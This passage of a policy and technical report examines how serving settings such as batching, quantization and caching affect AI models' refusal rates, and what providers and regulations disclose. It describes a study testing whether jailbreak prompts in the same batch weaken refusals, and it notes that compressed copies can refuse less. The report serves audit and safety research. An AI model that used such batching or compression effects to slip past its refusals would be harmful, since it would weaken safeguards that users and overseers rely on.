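Some servers can also return timings with each response. vLLM's *Per Request Metrics* describes an option that reports, for example, how long the answer took to generate. NVIDIA's *Per-Request Metrics (Experimental)* describes a similar option, off by default, that adds timings and token counts to responses from NIM, a set of packaged model servers. A customer might guess from slow responses that the server was busy, but a long prompt, a slower GPU or a network delay could also slow them.

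### Does storage explain the gap?

NVIDIA estimates how much space Dynamo's records take before compression, assuming 600 bytes per record. In sampled mode, Dynamo saves one record every five seconds for each rank (a parallel copy of the engine), or 17,280 records and about 10.4 MB per day. In full mode, it saves a record for every step, which at ten steps per second comes to 864,000 records and about 518 MB per day.

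Ten steps per second is slow for a small model. At the 90 steps per second in vLLM's sample log, full mode would produce about 4.7 GB per rank per day. Cloud storage typically costs a few cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping a month of these records would cost a few dollars per rank. That is negligible next to the cost of the GPU, so the cost of storage can't be why servers keep so little.

Sampled mode would be enough for some purposes. It records only one step in 50 at NVIDIA's assumed speed, but its 17,280 readings a day show the distribution of batch sizes well. Each reading also gives the number of requests directly, which vLLM's histogram doesn't.

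Dynamo's default settings limit how long the records last. It keeps four files per worker, each holding up to 268 MB before compression, and deletes the oldest when it starts a new one. In full mode, this covers about two days at ten steps per second and less than six hours at 90. An auditor checking an answer from the previous week would find no records unless the operator had raised the limit or copied the files elsewhere.

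Traces take up more space than step records because they contain entries for each request. NVIDIA estimates that SGLang's default tracing level produces about 1.6 million entries per hour for one model, compared with 36,000 step records per hour at ten steps per second. Dynamo defaults to a lower level that omits the entries repeated for every token. But a server can record which requests were in each batch without writing a separate entry for every request at every step.

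### What the missing data cost Study C

Study C found no sign that the content of a batch affects refusals, but Banterhearts could not control the batches. It sent each test prompt at the same moment as the seven prompts meant to share its batch, but vLLM's scheduler decided which requests ran together. Banterhearts had no access to the scheduler's decisions and had to rely on the server's logs or timing. It could confirm the intended batch for 2,466 of the 11,151 answers it checked, or 22.1%.

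Banterhearts Research Lab works through what this could mean. Suppose that jailbreaks in the same batch really do lower refusals by 10 percentage points. If only 22.1% of the 468 test prompts shared a batch with jailbreaks, that is about 103 prompts, and the other 365 behaved as if they had run alone. The effect across all the prompts is then

measured effect = share exposed × effect on exposed prompts = 0.221 × 10 ≈ 2.2 points.

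That is below the study's detection threshold of 4.7 points. By the same formula, the true effect would have to be at least 21 points to be detectable.

This calculation treats every unconfirmed case as unexposed, which is probably too pessimistic. Failing to confirm a shared batch doesn't prove that the prompt ran alone. With seven jailbreaks alongside, the three models took on average 10%, 32% and 64% longer to answer the same set of prompts. This suggests that many of the unconfirmed prompts did share steps with their neighbours, although time spent in the queue could also explain some of the delay. The result depends heavily on how many did:

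| Prompts that shared the intended batch | How a 10-point effect would appear | Smallest true effect the study could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Only the confirmed 22.1% | 2.2 points | 21 points |
| The confirmed cases and half of the others, 61% | 6.1 points | 7.7 points |
| All of them | 10 points | 4.7 points |

Study C therefore rules out a very large effect from jailbreaks in the same batch. Nobody recorded the data needed to tell whether it also rules out a moderate one. Kadadekar acknowledges that the low rate of confirmation biases the study toward finding no effect.

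Banterhearts could have compared refusals among the 2,466 confirmed cases alone, but did not. That comparison would have its own weakness, since the confirmed cases may differ from the rest. For example, long answers spend more time on the server, so it is probably easier to confirm that they shared a batch.

The same gap weakened another part of the study, which varied how long the test prompt and its neighbours overlapped. Some neighbours started up to a second before the test prompt. The researchers estimated the overlap by assuming that every answer took three seconds. But in the main test, half of the smallest model's answers to safety prompts took less than about half a second, even with seven harmless neighbours. So a neighbour that started a second early had probably often finished before the test prompt arrived. The refusal rate hardly changed across the eight timings, as one would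 expect if the timings made little difference to the actual overlap.

### What a membership log would involve

Banterhearts Research Lab proposes fixing this by having the engine log the time and the IDs of all requests in each pass of the model. It estimates that this would take a few hundred lines of code, which seems plausible. vLLM's iteration log already calculates its counts from the scheduler's output, which lists the requests chosen for the step, so the engine has the IDs when it writes the totals. Dynamo also sets a precedent by getting vLLM's records from a modified scheduler.

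A useful log would need a little more than IDs and times. Each copy of the engine runs its own batches, so every entry would have to identify the copy. The log should also give the number of tokens the engine computed for each request in that step and the number it read from the cache, since both can change the order of the sums. The IDs would have to match those on the answers so that the operator could find the entries for a particular prompt.

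The simplest version would repeat the full list of IDs at every step. With 40 requests in the batch and 16 bytes per ID, that adds 640 bytes to each record and roughly doubles its size. A smaller log would record only when a request joins or leaves the batch. Suppose 40 requests are always running at ten steps per second, and each answer is 300 tokens long. Each request then stays in the batch for about 30 seconds, and the server handles about 115,000 requests per day. At two entries per request and 60 bytes per entry, the log would grow by about 14 MB per day, not much more than Dynamo's sampled records. Requests that the scheduler drops and later resumes would add a few entries, as would long prompts that the engine processes in chunks.

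The effect on speed is less certain. The engine would have to copy the IDs inside the inner loop, but it could pass them to a separate process for writing, as SGLang's tracing can. Dropping records when the queue is full, as Dynamo does, would be harder to accept here, because in a log of only arrivals and departures, one missing entry makes the record of every later batch wrong until the request leaves. The engine would therefore also need to write out the full list from time to time.

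A deployer worried about overhead could keep the log on a few servers, or run it for a few minutes each hour. vLLM's optional statistics on cache use are already sampled in a similar way, covering 1% of cache blocks by default. Sampling the log would be enough to estimate how often safety prompts share a batch and with how many others. It would help explain a particular harmful answer only if the sample included that answer. Even without text, a full log would show which customers were active at the same moment, so operators may hesitate to keep one for long.

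## What do providers publish about serving today, and what must they publish?

Developers publish a great deal about their safety tests but little that connects those tests to the servers the public uses. The bank that read a 99% refusal rate on a model card would want to know which version the developer tested, whether that version now answers the bank's requests, and what settings each server used. A few documents name the tested version, but the two main surveys found no provider that lets outsiders confirm the same version is answering. The rules now in force leave most serving settings to the provider's discretion.

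### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see and that the provider doesn't disclose. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much outsiders can learn about such changes. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Abraham and Bucknall answered 29 questions about each developer using only public documents and ordinary API access. They answered four other questions about each of seven hosts.

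The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere had 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

One person scored all the providers. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently. A low score means outsiders can verify little, and it isn't evidence that a company behaved badly in private.

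The 29 questions cover version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations and reproducibility. None covers the batching, caching, hardware or number format used in a developer's own service. A developer could therefore get full marks without giving an auditor enough information to recreate its production conditions. Abraham and Bucknall left out routing and load balancing because no provider in the sample reveals in its API responses where it sent a request.

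One question does relate indirectly to batching, since it covers whether repeated requests at a temperature of zero give consistent answers. If Thinking Machines Lab is right that changing load makes the answers of nearly all services vary, few are likely to deserve that point.

### Where the chain of custody breaks

A chain of custody would let an outsider trace an answer to the model version that produced it, and then to that version's safety evaluation. The Scorecard shows how much of this tracing each developer's documents allow.

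| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which fixed version each general name refers to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the fixed version tested | 1 of 9 |
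| A way to trace an API answer to the evaluation of the version served | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 was among the fullest in the sample, but the system card doesn't match its safety scores to a dated version of the model. The scores are for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can request the dated version "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An auditor therefore can't tell whether the scores apply to the version a customer requested.

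Anthropic is the developer that names the version it tested. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, the evaluations used the final released snapshot (a saved copy of the model at one point in training). But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Those scores don't describe the product, though reporting the highest is a sensible way to look for the worst case.

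The version name in an API response is also only the provider's claim. Customers have no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match those used in the evaluation.

General names are even less informative. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months, so a customer who never changed their code would have used several different models. DeepSeek did record the changes publicly. Chatbot users often have less information, since none of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated version it runs.

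Changelogs give only a partial history. Eight of the nine developers keep one, mostly to announce new models and prices. Only two report changes that affect safety. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the developers that report changes in how an existing version behaves, with four in one place and three in another.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a second review, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same main result. It examined documents from seven developers and six hosts and found no complete chain of custody, meaning a named version in the evaluation, a matching identifier in the API, and a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or limit how far the old results apply. The two samples probably overlap, so the reviews are not fully independent. The ICML paper also tested some services directly and found that behaviour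 could vary with the language of the prompt and over time.

Results are similar in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores large developers on a much broader set of questions. According to Abraham and Bucknall, disclosure after deployment was one of the weakest areas across providers in its 2025 edition.

All of this evidence concerns which model is running. An outsider who can't determine even that is unlikely to learn how many requests the provider batched together.

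### What hosts disclose

Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four on the host questions, much higher than the developers' average. The hosts did worst on the question that matters most for refusals, which is whether they tell customers the number format in which they serve each model. Together AI does, but Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate do not.

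Together and Groq both serve OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Together lists it as running in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't name a format. OpenAI released the model in MXFP4, so Together's entry doesn't mean that Together compressed it further. Groq's customers can't tell whether Groq kept that format or converted the weights to another.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that Together's practice proves such disclosure is feasible, and that other hosts are choosing not to disclose. Their argument is convincing for the number format, which stays fixed until someone changes it. Batch sizes may be harder to publish because they change many times a second.

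Replicate is the only company in the sample that identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code calculated from the deployed files, and keeps older versions available. An evaluator who records the code can later request the same version, but the code doesn't cover the traffic on the server.

A model can also differ between a host and its developer for reasons unrelated to precision. Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's API does not, so a refusal rate measured on one may not hold on the other. Hosts also keep models longer than developers do. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Amazon listed it for another eleven months. If a developer updates its safety documents only for current models, customers who still use a retired model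 through a host may have no recent safety information about it.

### Terms that discourage testing

If providers disclose little, outsiders could try to measure the service themselves. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine developers have terms of service that could hinder this.

Cohere, which has the highest percentage on the Scorecard, also has the clearest ban on benchmarking. Its terms forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking. Among hosts, Together forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although it discloses more about precision than the other hosts.

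The count of six may overstate the obstacle to safety research. A university that measures how often a model refuses isn't building a competing product, so a court might well decide that the five broader clauses don't apply. But a provider can cut off a researcher long before any court considers the case. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause on competitors, and press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

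A deployer that published its serving configuration while forbidding tests would give outsiders a description that they had no permitted way to check.

### Test conditions in current system cards

System cards published since the Scorecard give fairly precise conditions for some safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a useful case because the two products have identical weights, so a customer could not identify which one was answering even with a perfect check of the weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards.

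Anthropic tested the final snapshot on harmful requests in seven languages, with reasoning turned on. It ran the tests through the API with no system prompt, and through the public chatbot, claude.ai, with a nearly final version of its system prompt. The table shows how often the models avoided helping with a harmful request.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
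| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 gave an undesirable answer to 5.33% of the requests on the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. Anthropic attributes the lower rate on claude.ai to the safety instructions in the system prompt. Fable 5.1's rank among the four models also changed, from worst on the API to nearly tied for best on claude.ai.

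These figures are Anthropic's own evidence that one part of the serving configuration can strongly affect safety results. The 4.86-percentage-point difference is about thirty times Kadadekar's estimate for batching, although the tests and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison. Anthropic also notes that its grading was deliberately strict. Many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included steps for doing it more safely.

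The API column is probably more relevant to the bank. A company that builds its own service normally writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume it will get the claude.ai result.

Neither column describes the complete public service. Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time probes that monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise states that Anthropic tested the model as a coding and computer-use agent without these safeguards. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests among the models compared.

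Testing a model without its extra safeguards is useful because it shows what the model would do if they failed. Such tests should also overstate how often the deployed model gives harmful answers, since the safeguards should make those answers rarer. But changes in precision and batching can make refusals either more or less common, so a result obtained under settings that differ from deployment can't be treated as a worst case.

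Capability tests in the Fable 5.1 card also have a standard configuration. Unless otherwise noted, the model reasons at maximum effort with the default temperature and top-p, and Anthropic averages five attempts. Users who choose a lower effort get a different configuration and sometimes a better result. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, and at higher settings it made more small, unrequested changes.

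The safeguards seem to affect capability scores as well. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so chance could explain some of the gap, but blocked requests are a likely cause of the rest.

The conditions above all concern the snapshot, the prompt, the safeguards, sampling or the amount of reasoning. Readers need this information, and it probably includes the settings with the largest effects, but it doesn't identify the engine, the number format or the batches.

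### New versions, new modes and revised cards

External testers often see a model before it is finished. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day the model launched. Its observations date from 23 September, and elsewhere METR labels the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early". That label helps readers connect METR's two reports, but customers can't use it to request that snapshot through the API.

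A launch can also add a new way of serving the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Fast mode is probably a separate serving configuration, since smaller batches, different hardware or speculative decoding could each explain the speed, though this is an inference from how servers work. An auditor would want to know whether the safety tests covered both modes.

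Developers sometimes revise their cards after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it added a changelog entry noting that the previous text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. Such entries are valuable because readers can learn from them that the deployed system has changed as well as the document.

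OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a dated changelog. An entry from six days after publication clarifies how OpenAI tested whether the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, and adds limitations. The entry doesn't report a change to the service.

OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than its predecessor on challenging requests drawn from production. Using real requests makes a test's inputs more realistic, but it doesn't determine how the server runs the model.

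### What open-weight releases can and can't disclose

The developer of an open-weight model can describe the settings it used for testing and recommend settings to others. It usually can't describe the settings used in production, because every host has its own.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, and 75.2% had fields about safety. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, with no test method or observed failures.

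The 75.2% figure is a generous measure of disclosure because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related words, and a card can mention security or bias without reporting any test. They also found practically no link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation, so companies that choose a widely used model can't count on better information about its safety.

A chain of custody for an open model therefore needs documents from the developer that identify the weights and test conditions, and documents from the host that identify the weights and settings it uses. Without the host's documents, the bank could read an excellent model card and still not know whether its provider had compressed the model to 4 bits.

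### The EU's documentation rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply. The table lists the passages in each that come closest to addressing serving settings.

| Rule | Closest wording or requirement | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | For the most powerful models, how software components "build or feed into each other" | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
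| AI Act, Annex XII | Versions of relevant software; maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the context window | Companies that build the model into their own systems |
| Code, transparency chapter | Hardware and software needed to use the model; evidence of its authenticity | Authorities or companies building on the model, depending on the item |
| Code, safety chapter | The versions in use, how their safeguards differ, and the system prompt | The AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |

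Neither annex mentions batch size, numerical precision or caching. Whether the general phrases cover them is a matter of interpretation.

A serving engine is a software component, so the AI Office could argue that Annex XI entitles it to a description of the engine. But a developer could arguably satisfy the wording with a diagram showing that requests pass from a filter to the model and back, without revealing any settings. The requirement also applies only "where applicable", and only to models with what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

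Annex XII is more useful to the bank. If the bank builds the model into its own service, it should be entitled to this documentation. The annex expressly names one serving setting, the context limit. "Versions of relevant software" more naturally refers to the software a customer needs to use the model, though it could include the serving engine.

The code requests evidence of a model's authenticity. It suggests a secure hash for a model distributed as files, or the endpoint's web address for a model offered as a service. The hash identifies the files, but a developer can change what runs at a web address without changing the address.

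The code's safety chapter goes furthest, because it covers the system prompt and the differences between deployed versions, which are both part of the serving configuration in practice. It also calls for tests that match the expected context of use, for example by using equivalent tools. One could extend that principle to precision and batching, but the code doesn't do so explicitly. Most of this information goes to the AI Office, so the public and most outside researchers would never see it.

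### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic lists SB 53 and the EU's code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in a system card.

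The public sees the result, which is a clear advantage over the EU's rules. But the list doesn't cover how the developer serves the model, so a report could comply while leaving out the engine, the number format and even the system prompt used in the tests.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer cited a refusal test as evidence of low risk, knowing that its production servers used a compressed copy of the model that refused far less often, a regulator could argue that the statement was misleading. This reading of the law is untested, and it would be hard to apply to an effect as small as that of batching.

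Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These are mainly events such as deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. On an ordinary reading, the faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 would not have qualified. A serving fault that made harmful answers much more common might not qualify either, unless someone could show that serious harm followed.

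### When does a change have to be reported?

Most of these rules depend on words such as "material" or "substantial", which providers have a lot of freedom to interpret. This is Abraham and Bucknall's main criticism of current frameworks, and they propose specific behavioural triggers instead.

Under SB 53, each large developer explains in its published framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The public can at least read and criticise this test. If the framework counts only new training as substantial, the developer can switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights without publishing a new report.

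The AI Act requires developers to keep their documentation up to date, but its annexes don't say how large a change requires an update. The European Commission's guidelines add a rough threshold based on computing power, meant mainly for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Quantization, which compresses a model, would almost never reach that threshold, however much it changed the model's refusals, because it takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for training.

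The code's safety chapter is closer to what an auditor would need. Developers must update their reports when a model's capabilities, tendencies or use change materially, and one example is an increase in the computing power used at the time of answering. A larger reasoning budget could therefore require an update, as could a new number format if the developer knew that it changed the model's refusals. But the developer might never find out unless it repeated its safety tests after switching formats.

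A reporting rule could cover the limits within which batch sizes vary, or a switch to or from batch-invariant kernels. Neither the EU's annexes nor SB 53 contains such a rule. Requiring providers to report every change in batch size would not make sense, because batch size changes constantly on a busy server.

The rules leave a larger gap for companies that only host someone else's open-weight model. SB 53's duties apply to companies that train frontier models, and those in the AI Act's annexes apply to companies that put general-purpose models on the market. A host would probably have neither set of duties unless it modified the model heavily. This is again an interpretation, and other parts of EU law could apply to a host's product. But these hosts choose the serving configuration for many users of open models.

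### Audits in New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers. The shorter deadline helps only when an incident qualifies for reporting. Outsiders would learn about serving settings from a framework only if the developer chose to discuss them there.

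Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to the company's servers could compare the test server with the production servers, which a reader of a system card can't do. Auditors may not make that comparison, because an audit that mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework would cover serving settings only where the framework mentions them.

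Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House may produce audits sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments don't by themselves give the public access to the auditors' findings.

Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. They could require a developer to record the serving configuration of each safety test and to repeat the test when production settings change. This would be an ordinary internal control, similar to the records engineers already keep when they release software. It would give auditors something specific to check, even if the companies never published the settings.

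## What could a deployer disclose, and at what cost?

One page could hold most of what an outsider needs to know about how a deployer serves its model. It would list the fixed settings of the serving stack and describe how production traffic was distributed across batch sizes, caches and servers over a stated period. It would also list the conditions of the safety tests next to those of the public service. Several proposals for reporting safety tests include parts of this, but none includes batch sizes or numerical precision.

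### What earlier proposals ask about serving

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a developer could tell outside evaluators about deployment into three levels. The minimal level covers the system prompt and the tools and permissions the model has. The substantial level adds details of the model's connections to tools and data, and "inference-time settings" such as sampling parameters. The comprehensive level adds the design of the scaffolding, the program around a model that lets it work through long tasks.

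A developer could therefore reach the top level without naming its engine, number format or batch sizes. An evaluator could argue that "inference-time settings" covers all three, but the developer could just as easily disagree. Charnock and colleagues call a package of access that includes the substantial level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today, so listing a few more examples of inference-time settings would probably not make the package impractical.

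*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report must specify which version the developer tested and whether it was identical to the deployed one. For full credit, it must also give the sampling parameters and the limits on time and tokens. It must give results under other major conditions that matter for safety, such as different safeguards, or state that nobody ran such tests.

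One of STREAM's example answers compares test settings with production settings. The test allows 16,384 tokens per response, double the deployment limit, and 120 seconds, compared with 30 in deployment. Generous limits suit a capability test because it is meant to find the most a model can do. A refusal test is usually meant to predict what ordinary users will get, so a difference from production needs more explanation. STREAM doesn't cover the engine, hardware, precision, caching or batching.

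*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the context of an audit, such as who the auditors were, which parts of the system they examined and what access they had. Its most useful item for disclosing how a model is served is a list of obsolescence criteria, the changes that would make the audit out of date. The checklist has no item on how the deployer runs the model. Staufer and colleagues initially considered including the auditors' amount of computing power and type of chip. This point appeared in only four of the 25 works they reviewed, and the final checklist covers computing resources only in general terms.

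The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose for open-weight models focuses on where a model came from and how its developer trained it to refuse. It includes the size and date of the safety tests and a statement that the results apply only to one release. Under the card, changes such as merging two models or retraining a model's safety behaviour call for new tests. Quantization isn't listed among these changes, which is a serious gap, since some 4-bit copies refuse far less often than the original. The card also has no space for the serving stack used in the tests. A host could fill these gaps by attaching its own sheet to the developer's card.

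*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three existing reports with STREAM, partly to identify which of STREAM's requests developers would find hard to meet. A serving sheet would need a similar trial before a regulator made it compulsory.

### Fixed settings

A good description of a serving stack can be short. Kadadekar describes the stack used for the batch-invariance test in a few lines: an H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, vLLM 0.19.1, PyTorch 2.10.0 and Triton 3.6.0 (two libraries that vLLM relies on), FP16 weights, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a temperature of zero. A description of a production stack needs a few more entries. The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

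| Field | What a reader can infer | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, with a hash of the weights | Whether the test and the public service used the same files | At the next release |
| Engine and version | Which kernels and scheduling rules apply, and which known bugs | Within weeks |
| Hardware class and number of processors per copy | Whether someone else could reproduce the arithmetic | Within months |
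| Format of the weights and of the KV cache | Whether compression could have changed refusals | When the deployer changes format, perhaps once or twice in a model's life |
| Kernel mode (standard or batch-invariant) | Whether other users' requests can change an answer | Rarely |
| Batching limits | The largest batch a test would have to cover | Within months, as engineers tune the server |
| Sampling defaults | Whether the test used the settings that most users get | Usually at the next release |
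| System prompt, chat template, reasoning budget and context limit | Whether the model reads the same instructions and has room to finish | Within days or weeks for the system prompt, more slowly for the rest |

The entries have to be exact to be useful. The deployer should specify E4M3 or E5M2 rather than just "8-bit cache", and should name the quantization method and the software that produced the weights rather than just "4-bit weights".

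### Production distributions

Batch size changes at every engine step, so a deployer can only publish a distribution over a period, such as a month. The distribution should count output tokens, because a count of steps gives too much weight to quiet moments. If every request in a batch produces one token per step, then

share of output at size b = (b × number of steps at size b) ÷ total output tokens.

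Suppose a server generates 16,000 tokens in 1,600 steps at batch size 1, 600 steps at size 8 and 300 steps at size 32. If all steps take equally long, the server spends 64% of its time running a single request, but only 10% of its tokens come from batches of one, with 30% from batches of eight and 60% from batches of 32. The token percentages describe what users receive. Servers can already collect the necessary counts, and a sample of steps is enough. The percentages would change from month to month as traffic grows, and much faster after a product launch.

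A deployer could disclose cache use as one number, the share of prompt tokens that the server read from its cache instead of computing again. If this share is 45% in production and zero in the test, the two servers often grouped their sums differently. A new system prompt or a popular new application could change the share within days.

Routing shares show how much traffic went to each group of servers with its own configuration. If a safety test covered only the standard servers and 8% of requests went elsewhere, the test provides no direct evidence about that 8%. Routing can go wrong within hours, as it did with Claude in August 2025, and a monthly average would hide most of a short fault. A deployer should therefore report the highest hourly share as well as the monthly average.

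### A sample sheet

The sheet below is for an invented deployment. The deployer sent 1,000 harmful prompts to a test server one at a time, and the model refused 99.0% of them. The last column shows what the deployer learned by repeating the test with a single setting changed each time.

| Setting | Safety test, 3 November 2026 | Production, 1–30 November 2026 | Measured effect of the difference |
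|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Release 2.1 | Release 2.1 | No difference |
| Engine | vLLM 0.19.1 | vLLM 0.19.1 | No difference |
| Hardware per copy | 4 H100 GPUs | 4 H100 GPUs | No difference |
| Weights | BF16 | BF16 | No difference |
| KV cache | BF16 | 8-bit, E4M3 | Not measured |
| Kernel mode | Standard | Standard | No difference |
| Batching limit | 1 request | 32 requests | See next row |
| Output tokens by batch size | 100% at size 1 | 10% at size 1, 30% at size 8, 60% at size 32 | At size 32, 3 of 1,000 answers changed label: 2 to refusal, 1 to compliance |
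| Prompt tokens read from cache | 0% | 45% | Not measured |
| Default temperature | 0 | 1.0 | Not measured |
| System prompt | None | Version 12 | Refusals rose from 99.0% to 99.5% |
| Routing | One test server | 92% standard servers, 8% long-context servers | Long-context servers not tested |

The deployer's own rerun suggests that batch size matters little, although the batch-size row shows that 90% of the production output came from sizes the original test never used. The rerun found three changes in 1,000, or 0.3%, and with so few changes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9%.

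The bank from the earlier example should ask about the KV cache first. In production, the cache uses a format that has reduced refusals in at least one model, and the deployer hasn't checked whether it does so in this model. The bank should ask about temperature next, because a user who tries a harmful prompt several times at 1.0 may get different answers. The sheet doesn't settle either question, but the bank can use it to decide what to ask.

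### Batch sizes and the cost of running a service

Deployers have a good commercial reason to keep exact batch sizes secret. Anyone who knew the batch size could estimate the deployer's profit margin, because a competitor can already time how fast text arrives and look up what GPUs cost to rent. Suppose each user receives 40 tokens per second from a copy of the model on four GPUs, and each GPU costs $2 an hour. At a batch size of 32, the copy produces 1,280 tokens per second, or 4.6 million per hour, at a cost of about $1.74 per million. At a batch size of eight, the cost would be $6.94 per million.

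Publishing ranges removes most of this problem. If the card shows only that 60% of output came from batches of 9 to 64, that output could cost anywhere from $0.87 to $6.17 per million tokens. Percentages also hide the total number of requests and servers. Readers interested in safety lose little, because flips were equally common at sizes 2 and 32 in Study B's first seven models. That may not hold for every stack, so an auditor should still get the exact sizes.

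Companies already have ways to share such details in confidence. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and access limited to what each evaluator needs. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit sensitive details from a public report without penalty if an independent party, such as a government institute, receives the details and vouches for them in the report. For batch sizes, the institute could confirm in one sentence that the safety tests covered the conditions under which the company generates at least 90% of its production output.

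The computing cost of the reruns is small. At 300 tokens per answer and the prices above, 1,000 prompts sent one at a time would take about two hours and cost about $17. In batches of 32, they would take about four minutes. Staff time costs more, because someone has to read the answers that changed, keep the sheet up to date and deal with auditors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators and follow a common standard, so that they don't have to renegotiate the terms each time.

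### Other users' privacy

A log of which requests ran in each batch could reveal, even without any text, that a particular law firm was busy late on a Sunday night or that two companies tend to use the service at the same times. A monthly distribution of batch sizes avoids this problem because it doesn't identify anyone.

Deployers could replace customer names with hashed identifiers, but if they use an ordinary hash, anyone with a list of customer numbers can hash each one and look for matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this. Giving every request its own random identifier is safer still, because nobody can link two requests from the same customer. An auditor needs to recognise only their own test prompts. For the other requests in the batch, each request's token count is usually enough to reconstruct the rounding.

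Keeping the log for only a short time also helps, but it has to outlast the audit. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. If the deployer deleted its log after a week, most of the evidence would be gone before the auditor finished. It could instead keep the steps that included the auditor's prompts until the audit closes and delete the rest within days. A customer with a very unusual pattern of use might still be recognisable from times and lengths alone, so the log should never be public.

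### Help for attackers

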